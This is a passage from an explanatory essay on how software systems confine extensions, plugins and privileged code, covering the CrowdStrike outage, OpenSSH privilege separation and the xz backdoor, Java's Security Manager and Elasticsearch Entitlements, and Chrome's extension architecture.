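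Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. Its crash reports covered only some of these devices, because customers choose whether to send reports. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024).

Driver signing could not have prevented this. Falcon's driver had a valid signature, and the file was data that the driver interpreted, so CrowdStrike could change the product's behaviour in the kernel without submitting a new driver. The company checked such files before release, but its checking program had a bug and passed this one. It also sent the file to customers generally instead of starting with a small group, and after the outage it promised to release these files in stages.

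### What vendors would lose outside the kernel

The outage led to calls for Microsoft to remove security companies from the kernel. Field Effect's *The brass tacks of Windows kernel access* (2024), written by someone with 25 years' experience of security drivers, called this reaction rational but expressed reservations. Vendors had practical reasons for using the kernel, and Microsoft accepted most of them in its analysis of the crash.

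One reason was visibility, since a kernel driver can observe the whole system and can start before malware that loads early. Watkiss of Sophos, quoted by the security news site CISO2CISO, said that kernel access was generally "necessary" for the functions that users expect of a modern security product. Microsoft eventually responded by offering much of the same information through interfaces that programs outside the kernel could use. Sophos offered its experience of comparable changes to its Mac and Linux products as possible guidance.

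Vendors were also concerned about performance. Moving large amounts of data out of the kernel for inspection takes time, and Microsoft agreed that a product analysing heavy network traffic might benefit from a driver. But it said many other tasks could run efficiently outside the kernel, where it had moved some of Windows's own work, including the code that reads font files. In 2024 it advised vendors to keep only a small sensor in the kernel and to handle updates and interpret content in user mode. Under that arrangement, CrowdStrike's bad file would probably have crashed a process that Windows could restart.

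Vendors want their products to resist tampering, so that neither malware nor a dishonest employee with administrator rights can switch them off. A kernel driver helps, but so does the protection that Windows gives to selected user-mode processes. Neither is reliable against an attacker who controls another kernel driver. Staying in the kernel protects a product less than it might appear to, because the security driver has no more power than the driver attacking it.

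Competition was the oldest concern. Microsoft's own security product, Defender, also uses kernel drivers, and rivals feared that it would keep its kernel access while they lost theirs. After the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close the kernel as Apple had done, because of a 2009 undertaking to the European Commission to give rival security products the same access to Windows as its own. On that reading, Microsoft could move other companies out of the kernel if it held Defender to the same terms. Microsoft replied, in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, that the process "has to be equal and transparent", and dozens of security vendors commented on the design.

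### The new platform

Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that they agreed that customers benefit from a choice of security products, and that vendors should share more about how they release updates and handle failures. That November, the company announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make failures rarer and recovery faster. Microsoft said its security partners would release updates gradually and monitor the results as part of the initiative. It also announced a tool to remotely repair machines that could not start, and new interfaces that would let security products run outside the kernel.

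Those interfaces became the Windows endpoint security platform. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected vendors a private preview in July 2025, and the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), the first release covers file systems, processes, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources programs are using. Security products are notified of events in these areas and can block them. Windows also has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up.

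The platform still uses a kernel driver, but Microsoft now supplies it. DbgMan (2026), an independent researcher, analysed the software in *WESP* and found that the driver is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The security vendor's software converts its rules into a compact decision structure and uploads them to the driver. The driver compares events with the rules, notifies the security product and can block process starts, registry changes and file operations. Because much of the filtering happens in the kernel, the product need not inspect every event itself, which should ease some performance concerns.

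This resembles BPF programs in Linux but is more restrictive, since a vendor uploads rules rather than a program. A mistake in a vendor's own code should now crash only that vendor's process, but one in Microsoft's driver could affect every product that uses it, so the driver becomes part of the trusted computing base for all of them.

DbgMan also found that the driver accepts rules only from a protected process with a particular entry in its security credentials. This keeps ordinary programs from reprogramming the safety layer, but it also makes vendors depend on conditions set by a competitor.

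Eight companies have announced products that will use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release theirs before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike and ESET were to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's Defender was due in preview. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI were to follow by the middle of that year. Defender's inclusion is some evidence that Microsoft is holding itself to the same terms, although a preview doesn't commit Microsoft to giving up its own drivers.

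The other companies have not promised to give up their kernel drivers either. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the change as a partial transition. Alex Ionescu of CrowdStrike said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" his customers already had. Microsoft's list of areas for the first release does not include network traffic, which many vendors collect through kernel drivers.

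Moving security products entirely into user mode would protect Windows from faults in those products, but they would still depend on a kernel shared with every driver on the machine. A flawed driver can stop a product in user mode too, so driver signing, the blocklist and memory integrity would remain just as necessary.

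## OpenSSH: privilege separation and the xz backdoor

OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to another computer over an encrypted connection. Its server, sshd, needs root's authority to check passwords and start sessions for any user, but it also reads data from anyone who connects. Until 2002, the same process did both jobs, so an attacker could use a mistake in the code that read network data to take control of the whole machine. The parts of an ordinary program can run as separate processes, unlike the drivers in a kernel, so OpenSSH's developers split the server in two.

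### The monitor and the child

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) call this design privilege separation. When someone connects, sshd starts a process called the monitor, which keeps root's authority. The monitor then forks, creating a second process as a copy of itself. This child switches to an otherwise unused user identity and confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files before it starts reading from the network. It then handles most of the SSH protocol.

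The child can't open the password database or read the server's private key, so it must send the monitor a request when it needs either. The monitor accepts only the types of request listed in a fixed table and doesn't reveal secrets in its replies. To prove the server's identity, for example, the child sends a short value computed from the opening messages and gets back a signature, but never sees the private key.

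The requests the monitor will accept also depend on how far the login has got:

1. At the start, the child may request only the parameters for setting up encryption and the signature that proves the server's identity, once each.
2. After that, it may ask only whether a user name is valid.
3. Once the monitor has looked up the user, the child may ask it to check a password or a public key. A public key takes two requests, one to find out whether the key may log in to the account and another to verify the signature the user made with it.
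4. When a check succeeds, the monitor ends the login phase and switches to a different table.

If the child sends a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down, so the design fails closed. An attacker who has taken over the child can't get in by claiming that the login succeeded, because the monitor determines that itself.

After login, the session should have the user's rights, but Unix doesn't let an unprivileged process take on another identity. The child therefore passes its state to the monitor and exits. This state includes the encryption keys, message counters, buffered data and any compression state. The monitor creates a new child, which takes on the user's identity and continues the session. The new child unpacks most of the state, so that corrupted data can't harm the monitor. The zlib compression library kept its state in memory it had allocated itself, which would have been lost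 when the first child exited. The developers had zlib use memory shared with the monitor instead.

The new child still has to ask the monitor for anything that requires root, such as creating a terminal for the user.

### What stayed privileged

Provos and colleagues found that, including libraries, 8,391 of about 26,000 lines of code (32.3 per cent) still ran with special privileges. For OpenSSH's own code, the share was 25 per cent. They estimated that two-thirds of future programming errors would therefore not give an attacker extra privileges, although this assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. To separate privileges, the developers altered about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added roughly 3,000. Logins took almost exactly as long as before.

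Past flaws are better evidence than the line count. Provos and colleagues went through five and concluded that privilege separation would have contained them all:

- An error in a function that processed network packets could give an attacker root without logging in. Under the new design, that function runs in the unprivileged child.
- A flaw in zlib might have had the same result. No audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it, because the mistake was in someone else's library.
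- A flaw in one method of checking a user's identity, called challenge-response authentication, also gave root without a login.
- Two more flaws, in OpenSSH's channel code and its support for the Kerberos login system, let a user who had already logged in become root. With privilege separation, that user would have gained nothing beyond their existing rights.

The developers built the design before some of these flaws were discovered, so they had not simply fitted it to known cases. An attacker who controlled the child could still use up the machine's resources, open network connections from inside it, or look for mistakes in how the monitor handled requests.

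Privilege separation was designed from the start partly to protect against faulty libraries. In the March 2002 announcement, which Slashdot's *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety* reproduced, Niels Provos gave bugs in third-party libraries as his example of what the design would make less harmful. In the xz case, someone had deliberately made a library malicious.

### A compression library in the login server

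On 29 March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund reported malicious code in liblzma, the library in the xz compression tools (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The backdoor, tracked as CVE-2024-3094, affected xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. According to *OpenSSH Backdoors*, a post on the security research blog Isosceles, the attacker had spent a long time winning the project's trust and had joined its core development team. The altered library let the holder of a particular private key connect to an SSH server and run any code there.

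OpenSSH does not use liblzma. The library reached sshd through systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions. A service can notify systemd when it is ready, and several distributions, including Debian, had patched OpenSSH to do so. Their patch called a function in systemd's library, libsystemd, which needed liblzma for a separate task, reading compressed log files. Sshd never read those files, but Linux loaded both libraries whenever sshd started.

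Colin Watson, who packages OpenSSH for Debian, explained on the news site LWN (cjwatson, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*) that OpenSSH's developers came from the BSD family of operating systems, which do not use systemd, and had no interest in supporting it. Distributions therefore maintained the systemd patch themselves.

Years earlier, Stuge (2018) had called a dependency on libsystemd undesirable for security in *openssh 7.6 and 7.7 on Oracle Linux 7 (compiled from source)*. The notification is only a short message to a local socket, so he wrote a small function to send it directly and offered it to OpenSSH. In June 2023, he repeated that nobody should link libsystemd into sshd and noted that his code "didn't go anywhere" (Stuge, 2023).

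Freund found the backdoor because SSH logins on his Debian machine were using too much processor time. A rejected login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library, up from 0.3. Few distributions had adopted the affected versions by then, most of them only in pre-release editions.

### Why the separation did not contain it

Linux loads a program's linked libraries when the program starts. Recent versions of sshd run a fresh copy of the program for each connection to get a new random memory layout, as a message quoted by Bachmeyer (2024) explains. Each connection therefore began with a root process that loaded liblzma and became the monitor before creating the unprivileged child, so both processes had the library in memory.

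Freund recorded the altered library running while the server verified a user's public key, before login was complete. The monitor verifies keys, and Provos and colleagues had listed the code for this as privileged. The altered library could therefore run inside the monitor, with root privileges, during authentication. Analysts later found that it could also replace the messages the monitor sends to the child process, including the one that reports whether a password was correct.

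The table of permitted requests could not stop the xz backdoor, because code inside the monitor can act without sending a request. The design could contain the zlib flaw of 2002 because an attacker had to send zlib harmful data to exploit it, and only the unprivileged child decompressed data from the network. Provos and colleagues counted all 4,091 lines of zlib as unprivileged because only the child ran them, although the monitor was the same program and had loaded zlib too. That classification works for accidental flaws, but malicious code in a library can run in any process that loads it, even if the process never uses the library for its intended purpose.

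A linked library is therefore an extension, even though it isn't usually called one. Distributors, rather than OpenSSH's developers, had added liblzma to sshd, where it ran in-process with sshd's full authority. Administrators usually choose their plugins and can look up which ones they have installed, but liblzma came in as a dependency of libsystemd, which the distributors had linked to sshd for a single function.

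Such additions can greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. Isosceles estimates that sshd contains code from about five packages when built from the original source, but from around 30 on a typical distribution that uses systemd. In *Debian openssh option review* (2024), OpenSSH developer Damien Miller recalled that attackers had already used an indirect library dependency against sshd about ten years earlier.

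### Removing the dependency

On 5 March 2024, before Freund's disclosure, systemd's developers accepted a change that made libsystemd load its compression libraries only when needed. They wanted to make start-up images smaller, but the change would also have closed the attackers' route into sshd. Solar Designer (2024), a security developer, pointed out the change in the same mailing-list discussion and wondered whether it had prompted the attackers to hurry.

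The change shipped in systemd 256, which the project announced on 11 June 2024. The release notes, reproduced in *systemd 256 released* (Jernberg, 2024), list liblzma among the libraries that systemd now loads on demand. They also mention new manual examples that show programmers how to send the notification without libsystemd.

An LWN reader, job, thought that loading libraries on demand would hide the problem and make a compromised library harder to diagnose. Another reader, bluca, replied that sshd would never have loaded liblzma under the new arrangement, because it did not read compressed logs (job and bluca, 2024). On a Fedora mailing list, Petr complained that the change would make it harder to identify the libraries a program really used with tools that inspect it without running it. Systemd 256 partly addresses this by adding a note to its program files that lists the libraries they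 may load, which other tools can read.

OpenSSH's own fix, *release 9.8* (2024), published on 1 July, removed libsystemd altogether by adding code that sends the notification directly, much as Stuge had suggested six years earlier. By then, sshd on Ubuntu 24.04 also no longer loaded liblzma.

Other libraries can still bring liblzma into sshd. Solar Designer quoted systemd developer Lennart Poettering's warning that the SELinux library also loads liblzma on some systems. sshd can load the SELinux library through PAM, a system of plugins that Linux programs use to check logins. Solar Designer did not find the liblzma dependency on the few systems he checked, and he noted that PAM plugins load too late for the xz backdoor to have worked that way. He added that an attacker could have written a different backdoor to use that route.

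Another approach is to remove unused code from the library. *MergeShuffle* (2026) tested this by recording which parts of the compromised liblzma an ordinary SSH login used, then rebuilding the library from only those parts. This disabled the backdoor without breaking normal logins. The method did not require identifying the malicious code, but it could also remove legitimate code that the recorded login did not use.

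### Dividing the server into separate programs

OpenSSH's developers were also dividing sshd further. In *Splitting sshd*, Miller (2024) announced the first step on 17 May, and it appeared in version 9.8. A small program called sshd now waits for connections and starts a second program, sshd-session, for each one. The SSH protocol code is no longer in sshd. The release also removed support for disabling privilege separation.

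This first step left the monitor and the unprivileged child in the same program. In *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*, Miller (July 2024) showed that sshd-session started as the monitor and then forked the child, so both still began with the same libraries in memory. He planned to move the child into its own program, then do the same for the process that serves the user after login and add a helper for PAM. He wrote that there would eventually be "no address-space inheritance", so no process would start with a copy of another's memory.

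The next part of that plan arrived in April 2025, when OpenSSH's *release 10.0* moved the code that handles the user's side of the login into a separate program, sshd-auth. This program runs in an "entirely disjoint address space" from the code that handles the rest of the connection. The monitor no longer has to load a library that only sshd-auth needs.

Dividing the server into separate programs lets developers and distributors choose libraries for each one and keep most libraries out of the privileged programs. This would not have stopped the xz backdoor if a distributor had still linked liblzma into the program containing the monitor. Even if liblzma had been confined to the program that waits for connections, the backdoor would have had root's authority, because that program runs as root too. The division does not remove mistakes in privileged code either. Version 9.8 also fixed a critical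 flaw that could let an attacker run code as root on some Linux systems.

Later releases tightened the boundaries between the processes. On Linux, a sandbox limits which system calls the unprivileged process can make. If this sandbox failed to start, sshd used to log the error and carry on, so it failed open. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026), published on 6 July, made the failure fatal. It also added stricter checks on the state that the processes pass to one another. On 11 August, OpenSSH's *release 10.5* made the server reject keys of disallowed types before parsing them, so strangers can reach less of the key-handling code.

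Distributions have also reduced their additions to OpenSSH. On 23 August 2026, Watson (2026) removed support for GSS-API, an interface to login systems such as Kerberos, from Debian's standard OpenSSH packages. Users who need it can install a separate version.

Attackers can also compromise sshd through code outside its own libraries, because any program running as root can alter it. Isosceles found code from 97 packages running as root on a newly started Ubuntu Server 22.04 machine. It therefore argues for applying least privilege to all code, whereas designers had mostly sandboxed code that handles untrusted data.

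## The Java Security Manager: a sandbox inside the program it guards

OpenSSH's developers gave the parts of their server different rights by running them as separate processes. The designers of the Java programming language tried to do the same inside a single process. A Java program runs on a virtual machine, which stops ordinary Java code from reading or overwriting arbitrary memory, so a Java plugin can't tamper with its host as easily as a driver can with a kernel. The program reaches files and networks through Java's standard libraries, and for almost thirty years those libraries could call an object named the Security Manager to check whether a sensitive operation was allowed. Java's maintainers disabled it in 2025. Some projects had relied on it to confine plugins, and one of them, the search engine Elasticsearch, built a replacement that also runs in-process.

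### From applets to permissions

Java 1.0 needed a sandbox for applets, small programs that a web browser downloaded and ran. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* describes the original model, in which code already on the computer had full access to resources such as the file system, while applets ran in a very restricted environment. Java then had only eight core packages, so its developers could add a call to the Security Manager wherever one was needed.

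*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal to retire the manager, describes how its job then grew. Developers wanted applets that could do more, so Java began to let users trust signed ones. The libraries also gained powerful features such as database connections, and the designers no longer wanted to give all trusted code access to everything. Java 1.2 therefore applied least privilege to local code too. Code had no special permissions by default, and users granted specific ones to code from specific sources. A plugin could now have fewer rights than the program that loaded it. The manager was supposed to both stop hostile code and limit the damage from honest mistakes.

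### Checking the whole call stack

Suppose a plugin tries to write to a file while the Security Manager is on.

1. The plugin calls the library code that opens files for writing.
2. That code looks up the current Security Manager and passes it the file's name.
3. The manager examines the call stack, which is the chain of methods (Java's functions) that have called one another to reach this point. It looks up the permissions of the code that each method belongs to.
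4. If any of that code lacks permission to write the file, the manager raises an error and the library never opens it.

Checking only the most recent caller would not be enough, because a plugin without file access could ask a more trusted library to open the file on its behalf. Number the methods on the stack from 1, the most recent, to *n*, the oldest, and let Pᵢ be the permissions of the code containing method *i*. The manager allows an operation only if the permission it needs is in

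P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

This is a restrict-only rule applied to callers.

Sometimes a library has to do something its caller isn't allowed to do. Mullan and Buckley give an example in *JEP 486*, the later proposal to disable the manager. A program without permission to read files asks for the local time, and Java's time library has to read a file of time zones to answer. The library therefore asserts its own privileges, which makes the manager stop examining the stack at that point. If method *k* does this, the manager considers only P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ and ignores the callers beyond it. The library is then responsible for making sure that its callers can't use the assertion to read some other file.

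### Why the design was fragile

Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough for people to verify completely. The Security Manager was a single object, but it worked only if library code called it in the right places. By the time Mullan and Buckley wrote, over 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and over 1,200 had to assert privileges of their own. An operation went ahead unchecked if a developer forgot the check, and untrusted code gained rights it had not been granted if a developer asserted privileges too broadly. All these methods were part of the trusted computing base, spread across many libraries, including those for networking, databases and graphics. Permissions also interacted unexpectedly. Mullan notes that some allowed a series of individually safe steps whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

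The Security Manager was an object in the same runtime as the code it restricted, and a program could call an ordinary library method to install or replace it. Once a manager was in place, its own policy controlled whether code could replace it, so a policy that granted the wrong permission let the restricted code remove the restrictions.

Removing the manager also removed every check at once, because library code typically looked up the manager and checked permissions only if it found one. Most Java programs ran without a manager, so the libraries had to fail open, but this gave attackers an obvious target. An exploit could bypass all the checks by making the runtime behave as if no manager had been installed.

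### How honest and hostile programs used it

Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox*, suspected that Java's security model offered far more flexibility than benign programs needed, and that the excess benefited attackers. They examined 36 open-source applications that interacted with the Security Manager and ten working Java 7 exploits from Metasploit, a collection of security-testing tools.

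Developers of the benign applications often misunderstood the security manager. FreeMind, a mind-mapping program, could run scripts embedded in a map. Its developers had written their own security manager to restrict those scripts but not the rest of the program. The researchers showed that a script could remove this manager.

The exploits usually switched the manager off and ran with the user's full rights. Some benign applications also changed or removed a manager while running, so a ban on all changes would have broken them. The researchers distinguished "defenseless" managers, whose policies already granted permissions that would let code get around them, from "self-protecting" managers, whose policies withheld those permissions. The benign applications changed only defenseless managers, whereas the exploits disabled self-protecting ones. The exploits also used code with few privileges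 to load code with more, which the benign applications did not do under a self-protecting manager.

Coker and colleagues turned these differences into two rules for the runtime to enforce. The first prevented any change to a self-protecting manager, and the second prevented code from loading more privileged code while such a manager was in place. The second rule alone stopped four of the ten exploits, and the two together stopped all ten. The benign applications they tested continued to work.

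Those results show that much of the manager's flexibility was unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence of how well the rules would have held up. The researchers had studied the same ten exploits when they devised the rules. The rules also blocked a step the exploits shared but did not repair the flaws that made it possible, so attackers might have found a way to do damage without that step.

In a message to Java's developers, Michael Maass (2015) called the sandbox practically "impossible to use manually without causing problems" but "extremely handy" when tools automated most of the work. His own tools rewrote an application's bytecode to enforce a policy. Elasticsearch's developers later adopted a similar technique.

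### The maintainers' case for retirement

Java's maintainers decided to abandon the Security Manager rather than repair it. By 2021, browsers no longer ran applets, which the manager was originally built to restrict. Mullan added that the manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness that industry leaders identified in 2020. It was designed to restrict code, but many current attacks send harmful data to code that is not malicious.

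Mullan's other objections were about how hard the manager was to use:

- **Brittle permissions.** A developer who wanted only to limit which files a program could read still had to grant every other permission the program needed. The manager had no way to express "everything except this".
- **Permissions that spread.** Because the manager checked the whole stack, an application that used a library usually needed the library's permissions as well as its own. Library authors could prevent this by asserting privileges, but few wanted to learn the rules for doing so safely. Developers often gave up and granted a program every permission.
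- **Slow checks.** The cost was high enough that Java left the manager off by default for programs started from the command line, which gave library authors little reason to support it.

In the forum discussion *Customize Java security manager settings*, a developer was writing a login plugin for Elasticsearch 5.1. The developer had granted the plugin permissions and could assert privileges in its code, but the checks still failed on background threads used by one of its libraries. Because the library was someone else's code, the developer asked how to turn the Security Manager off.

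Few applications used the Security Manager. Mullan could name only a few projects that supplied policies for it, including Elasticsearch and the web server Tomcat. The programming tool NetBeans used a custom manager mainly to stop plugins from shutting down the program and to observe what code was doing. Mullan and Buckley added that most applications that enabled the manager "blindly grant all permissions to their code". They based this on experience and gave no count, but they had some indirect evidence, because hardly anyone discussed the warnings about the manager that Java 17 began printing in 2021. Tomcat and several other projects then dropped their support.

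JDK 24, a 2025 release of Java's development kit, permanently disabled the Security Manager. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* describes the effect on software written to use it. If an administrator tries to start a program with the manager on, Java reports an error and exits. A library that checks for a manager at run time finds none and continues without permission checks, as it did before when no manager was enabled. A few libraries call the permission checks directly, and those checks now refuse every request.

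The maintainers recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system sandboxes instead, which are easier to use and enforce limits from outside the Java process. Mullan and Buckley say they never recommended the manager for sandboxing entire applications, and the newer tools are clearly better for that. But a container normally applies one set of limits to everything inside it. If a search server needs network access and its plugin does not, a container around both can't block the plugin's access without also blocking the server's. The developers would have to move the plugin into its own process, which would require substantial redesign if the host's plugins call its internal functions directly.

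### Projects that confined plugins with it

Elasticsearch is a server program that stores and searches large collections of documents, and its plugins run inside the server. Its maker, Elastic, turned the Security Manager on by default and tried to give each class of code only the permissions it needed. Elastic's *Scripting and the Java Security Manager* explains that this mattered particularly for scripts in languages such as Groovy, which could otherwise write files or open network connections.

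Elasticsearch used the security manager to limit the effects of exploits in Java, in third-party libraries and in Elasticsearch itself, and "to sandbox untrusted plugins", according to Elastic's *Breaking changes in 6.2*. From that release, a production server would not start if its policy granted all permissions, a shortcut Mullan later complained about. Elastic's *All permission check* describes granting them as "equivalent to disabling the security manager".

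In December 2021, a few months after Java 17 had marked the Security Manager for removal, a flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j let attackers run code on many Java servers. Elastic reported that the Security Manager had prevented this in Elasticsearch 6 and 7, although some older installations could still leak information. The flaw was accidental, so the case supports using the manager to limit the damage from mistakes, but it doesn't show that the manager could have contained a plugin written to escape it.

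OpenSearch, which began as a copy of Elasticsearch's code, also depended on the Security Manager. *Finding alternatives to security manager* (Kumar and Perkins, 2025) describes how OpenSearch used it extensively to restrict plugins' access to files, network connections and other resources. The alternatives it considers are limiting the whole server through systemd, running code on a different Java runtime called GraalVM, and intercepting calls with a Java agent, a component that can alter a Java program's code as it loads or runs. OpenSearch replaced the manager in version 3.0 with what the developers of Apache Solr, another search server, describe as an agent. In a proposal for their own software, they warned that on Java 24 Solr would "run unprotected without sandboxing file access". They suggested a few simple protections, such as limits on file paths and on which code could start other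 programs, rather than rebuilding the manager.

Mullan and Buckley had considered providing an official way to intercept library calls. They tried several prototypes but decided that projects' requirements varied too much, and they were unwilling to maintain an open-ended set of interception points. Each project's developers therefore have to decide which library calls are dangerous and keep that list up to date as Java changes.

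### Elasticsearch's entitlements

Elastic replaced the Security Manager with Entitlements, which, according to Elastic, took over permanently in version 9.0 and was meant to retain a similar level of protection. In the forum discussion *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup*, Elasticsearch developer David Turner explained that the server attaches an agent to its own process as it starts. The agent then patches the running copy of Java's libraries, adding a check to each method that Elastic considers security-sensitive. This in effect restores some of the checks that Java's maintainers wanted to remove.

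When code calls one of these methods, the check identifies the caller's component, such as the server or a particular plugin. It then looks up that component's policy (Elastic's *All Classes and Interfaces*). If the policy doesn't allow the action, the check raises an error and the method does not run.

A plugin's author writes its policy in a file that comes with the plugin. Elastic's *Creating classic plugins* explains that the file lists entitlements for each Java module, a named unit of code. In Elastic's example, a plugin uses a separate client library to contact an online service. The library's module gets the entitlement to make network connections, and the plugin's own module gets only the one for managing threads. Under the Security Manager, the plugin would have needed the network permission too, unless the library had asserted its privileges. Entitlements avoid the spread of permissions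 that Mullan described. However, the check no longer covers every caller in the chain, so it doesn't detect when a library is acting for code that lacks the entitlement.

Plugin authors can't request every entitlement. In *I have a custom search plugin that I can install*, a user called eereiter wanted one that would let a plugin create class loaders, the objects that bring new code into a running Java program. The reply was that Elastic does not offer it to outside plugins and that nobody can turn Entitlements off. For available entitlements, the installer shows a large warning listing what the plugin requests, and a person installing it interactively has to confirm. An administrator therefore makes the decision, and may not know why a plugin needs, for example, to manage threads.

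Entitlements fail closed at start-up, which means the server does not start if the agent cannot attach. The forum discussion with Turner began when this happened after an upgrade to version 8.19.4. The apparent cause was an unusual arrangement of network storage for log files, but after more than two weeks the participants still had not found the exact problem. Users of the Security Manager had faced the opposite risk, because a program ran normally even if its manager was missing.

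Administrators who read their logs can also see run-time refusals. In *X-pack-security warnings after upgrading to 9.3.3* (2026), an administrator noticed new warnings that Entitlements had stopped Elastic's own security module from reading some files. Each warning named the component, module and class responsible. The server otherwise seemed to work normally, so the administrator would probably not have known about the refusals without the log.

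Elastic's stated aims have become more modest. Its current plugin documentation describes Entitlements as a way to limit, for example, the "potential fallout from remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities", and no longer includes the older promise to sandbox untrusted plugins. Turner likewise described the aim as low-level protection against such exploits. The narrower aim suits an in-process design. An attacker who exploits a mistake in a plugin at first gets only that plugin's entitlements, and if these don't include network access, stealing data becomes harder. But the author of a malicious plugin can request the entitlements it needs in its policy file, and the administrator may grant them. One entitlement lets a plugin load native code, which runs outside the virtual machine's protections. Elastic warns that such code "may alter the JVM or circumvent access checks", so an administrator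 who grants that entitlement is trusting the plugin with the whole server.

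## Browser extensions and the protections of web pages

A browser protects the user's computer from web pages and protects web pages from one another. Neither protection applied to Firefox's older extensions, which had the same access to the computer as any program the user ran. Chrome restricted its extensions much more tightly from 2009, and other browsers copied parts of its design. But a Chrome extension can still remove protections that a website has requested for its own pages.

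### Firefox's older add-ons

Barth, Saxena and Boodman studied Firefox extensions, called add-ons, in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010), when about a third of Firefox users had at least one. Add-ons ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read or change the user's files and start other programs. The researchers were mainly concerned about well-meaning developers who were not security experts. A mistake in an add-on that handled web pages could give a malicious site the same privileges as the add-on.

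Barth and colleagues examined 25 popular add-ons and found that 22 needed less than the full set of privileges. They also found that 19 used more powerful interfaces than they needed, which made it hard to reduce their privileges without rewriting them. The sample was too small to give a reliable percentage for all add-ons, but it showed that full access was mostly a convenience for developers.

Firefox kept the older system until version 57, released in November 2017. The replacement was modeled on Chrome's system, according to GUI Testing Wiki's *Sentinel. Securing legacy firefox extensions*.

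### How Chrome divides an extension

Google adopted the design that Barth and colleagues proposed. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) describes how it splits an extension into two kinds of component. Content scripts read and change web pages but have no access to browser features such as bookmarks or history. The core extension can use those features but doesn't work on pages directly. The two run in separate processes and exchange messages, the same technique that OpenSSH's developers applied to their server.

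Suppose an extension shows a definition when the user double-clicks a word. The content script sends that word to the core. The core has permission to contact the dictionary's server, so it fetches the definition and sends it back, and the content script displays it on the page.

The content script also needs protection from the page's own scripts, because both work on the same page. Chrome puts each in a separate "isolated world". Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that the scripts can all change the page and see each other's changes, but they can't exchange references to JavaScript objects. The page's scripts therefore can't reach the content script's variables or functions.

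The third defence is a list of permissions in the extension's manifest file. The list names the browser features the core may use and the websites it may contact. An attacker who takes over the core gets only these permissions and can't request more. About 1.4 per cent of extensions also included native programs, which none of these defences covered, so Google reviewed those extensions by hand before accepting them into its store.

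### A review of 100 extensions

Carlini and colleagues tested the design on the 50 most popular Chrome extensions of June 2011 and 50 chosen at random. They monitored each extension's network traffic, read its source code and confirmed each flaw by building an attack. They found 70 flaws in 40 extensions, and 27 of those had at least one flaw in the core.

Isolated worlds worked best, since only three extensions had flaws in their content scripts. Developers often inserted untrusted text into a page as HTML, which can contain scripts. When a content script did this, any script in the text ran in the page's world and gained none of the extension's powers. The core had no equivalent protection, and the same mistake caused 20 of its 50 flaws. Developers were unlikely to have been more careful when writing content scripts, so isolation probably explains most of the difference. The review tested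 how well isolation contained developers' mistakes, assuming that Chrome implemented it correctly.

Privilege separation was rarely needed, because attackers could rarely take over a content script. To see how well it would have worked if they had, the researchers examined the messages between the content script and the core in 61 extensions whose content scripts had no flaw that allowed a takeover. An attacker controlling the content script would have gained none of the core's permissions in 38 extensions, some in 19, and all in four. OpenSSH's monitor accepts only a fixed table of requests, which its developers designed carefully. Chrome provides the separate processes but leaves each extension's developer to decide what the core will do on request, and some developers let it do almost anything.

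The separation also did not protect against the most common source of flaws in cores. Of the 50 flaws, 44 involved scripts or data that the core itself had fetched over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the same network could alter them. The fetched material never passed through a content script.

Permissions limited the damage in about half the cases. Without them, a flaw in the core would have exposed all of the browser's privileges. Of the 27 extensions with such flaws, 12 would still have given an attacker access to every website the user visited. The other 15 would have exposed less, and four of those had no permissions.

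Many developers ignored optional precautions, so Carlini and colleagues recommended compulsory ones. Banning both scripts embedded in HTML and scripts loaded over unencrypted connections would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. Most extensions would have needed changes, but none would have lost a feature permanently. Google adopted a slightly stricter policy for Chrome 18, partly because of the study.

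The review also found 17 extensions that added flaws to the websites they changed. Chrome's design protected extensions from websites and limited what a faulty extension could do to the browser, but it did not protect the websites themselves.

### How an extension can remove a site's protections

When a server sends a web page, it also sends headers, which are lines of information about the page. Security headers tell the browser which protections to apply. One of them, X-Frame-Options, controls whether other sites may display the page inside a frame. Without this control, a malicious site could hide the page in a frame and trick the user into clicking the page's buttons, an attack known as clickjacking. The value DENY forbids all framing, while SAMEORIGIN allows it only within the same site. If Chrome doesn't recognise the value, it ignores the header, which leaves the page without this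 protection.

Another header, Content-Security-Policy, lists the sources from which a page may load scripts and other material. If an attacker inserts a script into the page, the browser can refuse to run it because it doesn't come from an approved source.

Chrome's original extension system gave extensions a way to change these headers before the browser acted on them. Google's *chrome.webRequest* documents the process:

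1. The server sends the page and its headers.
2. Chrome passes the headers to a function in the extension and waits for it to return.
3. The function may return a different set of headers.
4. Chrome continues as if the server had sent the new set.

To do this, an extension needed permission to observe network requests, permission to pause them, and permission for the sites concerned. It couldn't change the enforcement code in Chrome, but it could edit the instructions before that code enforced them.

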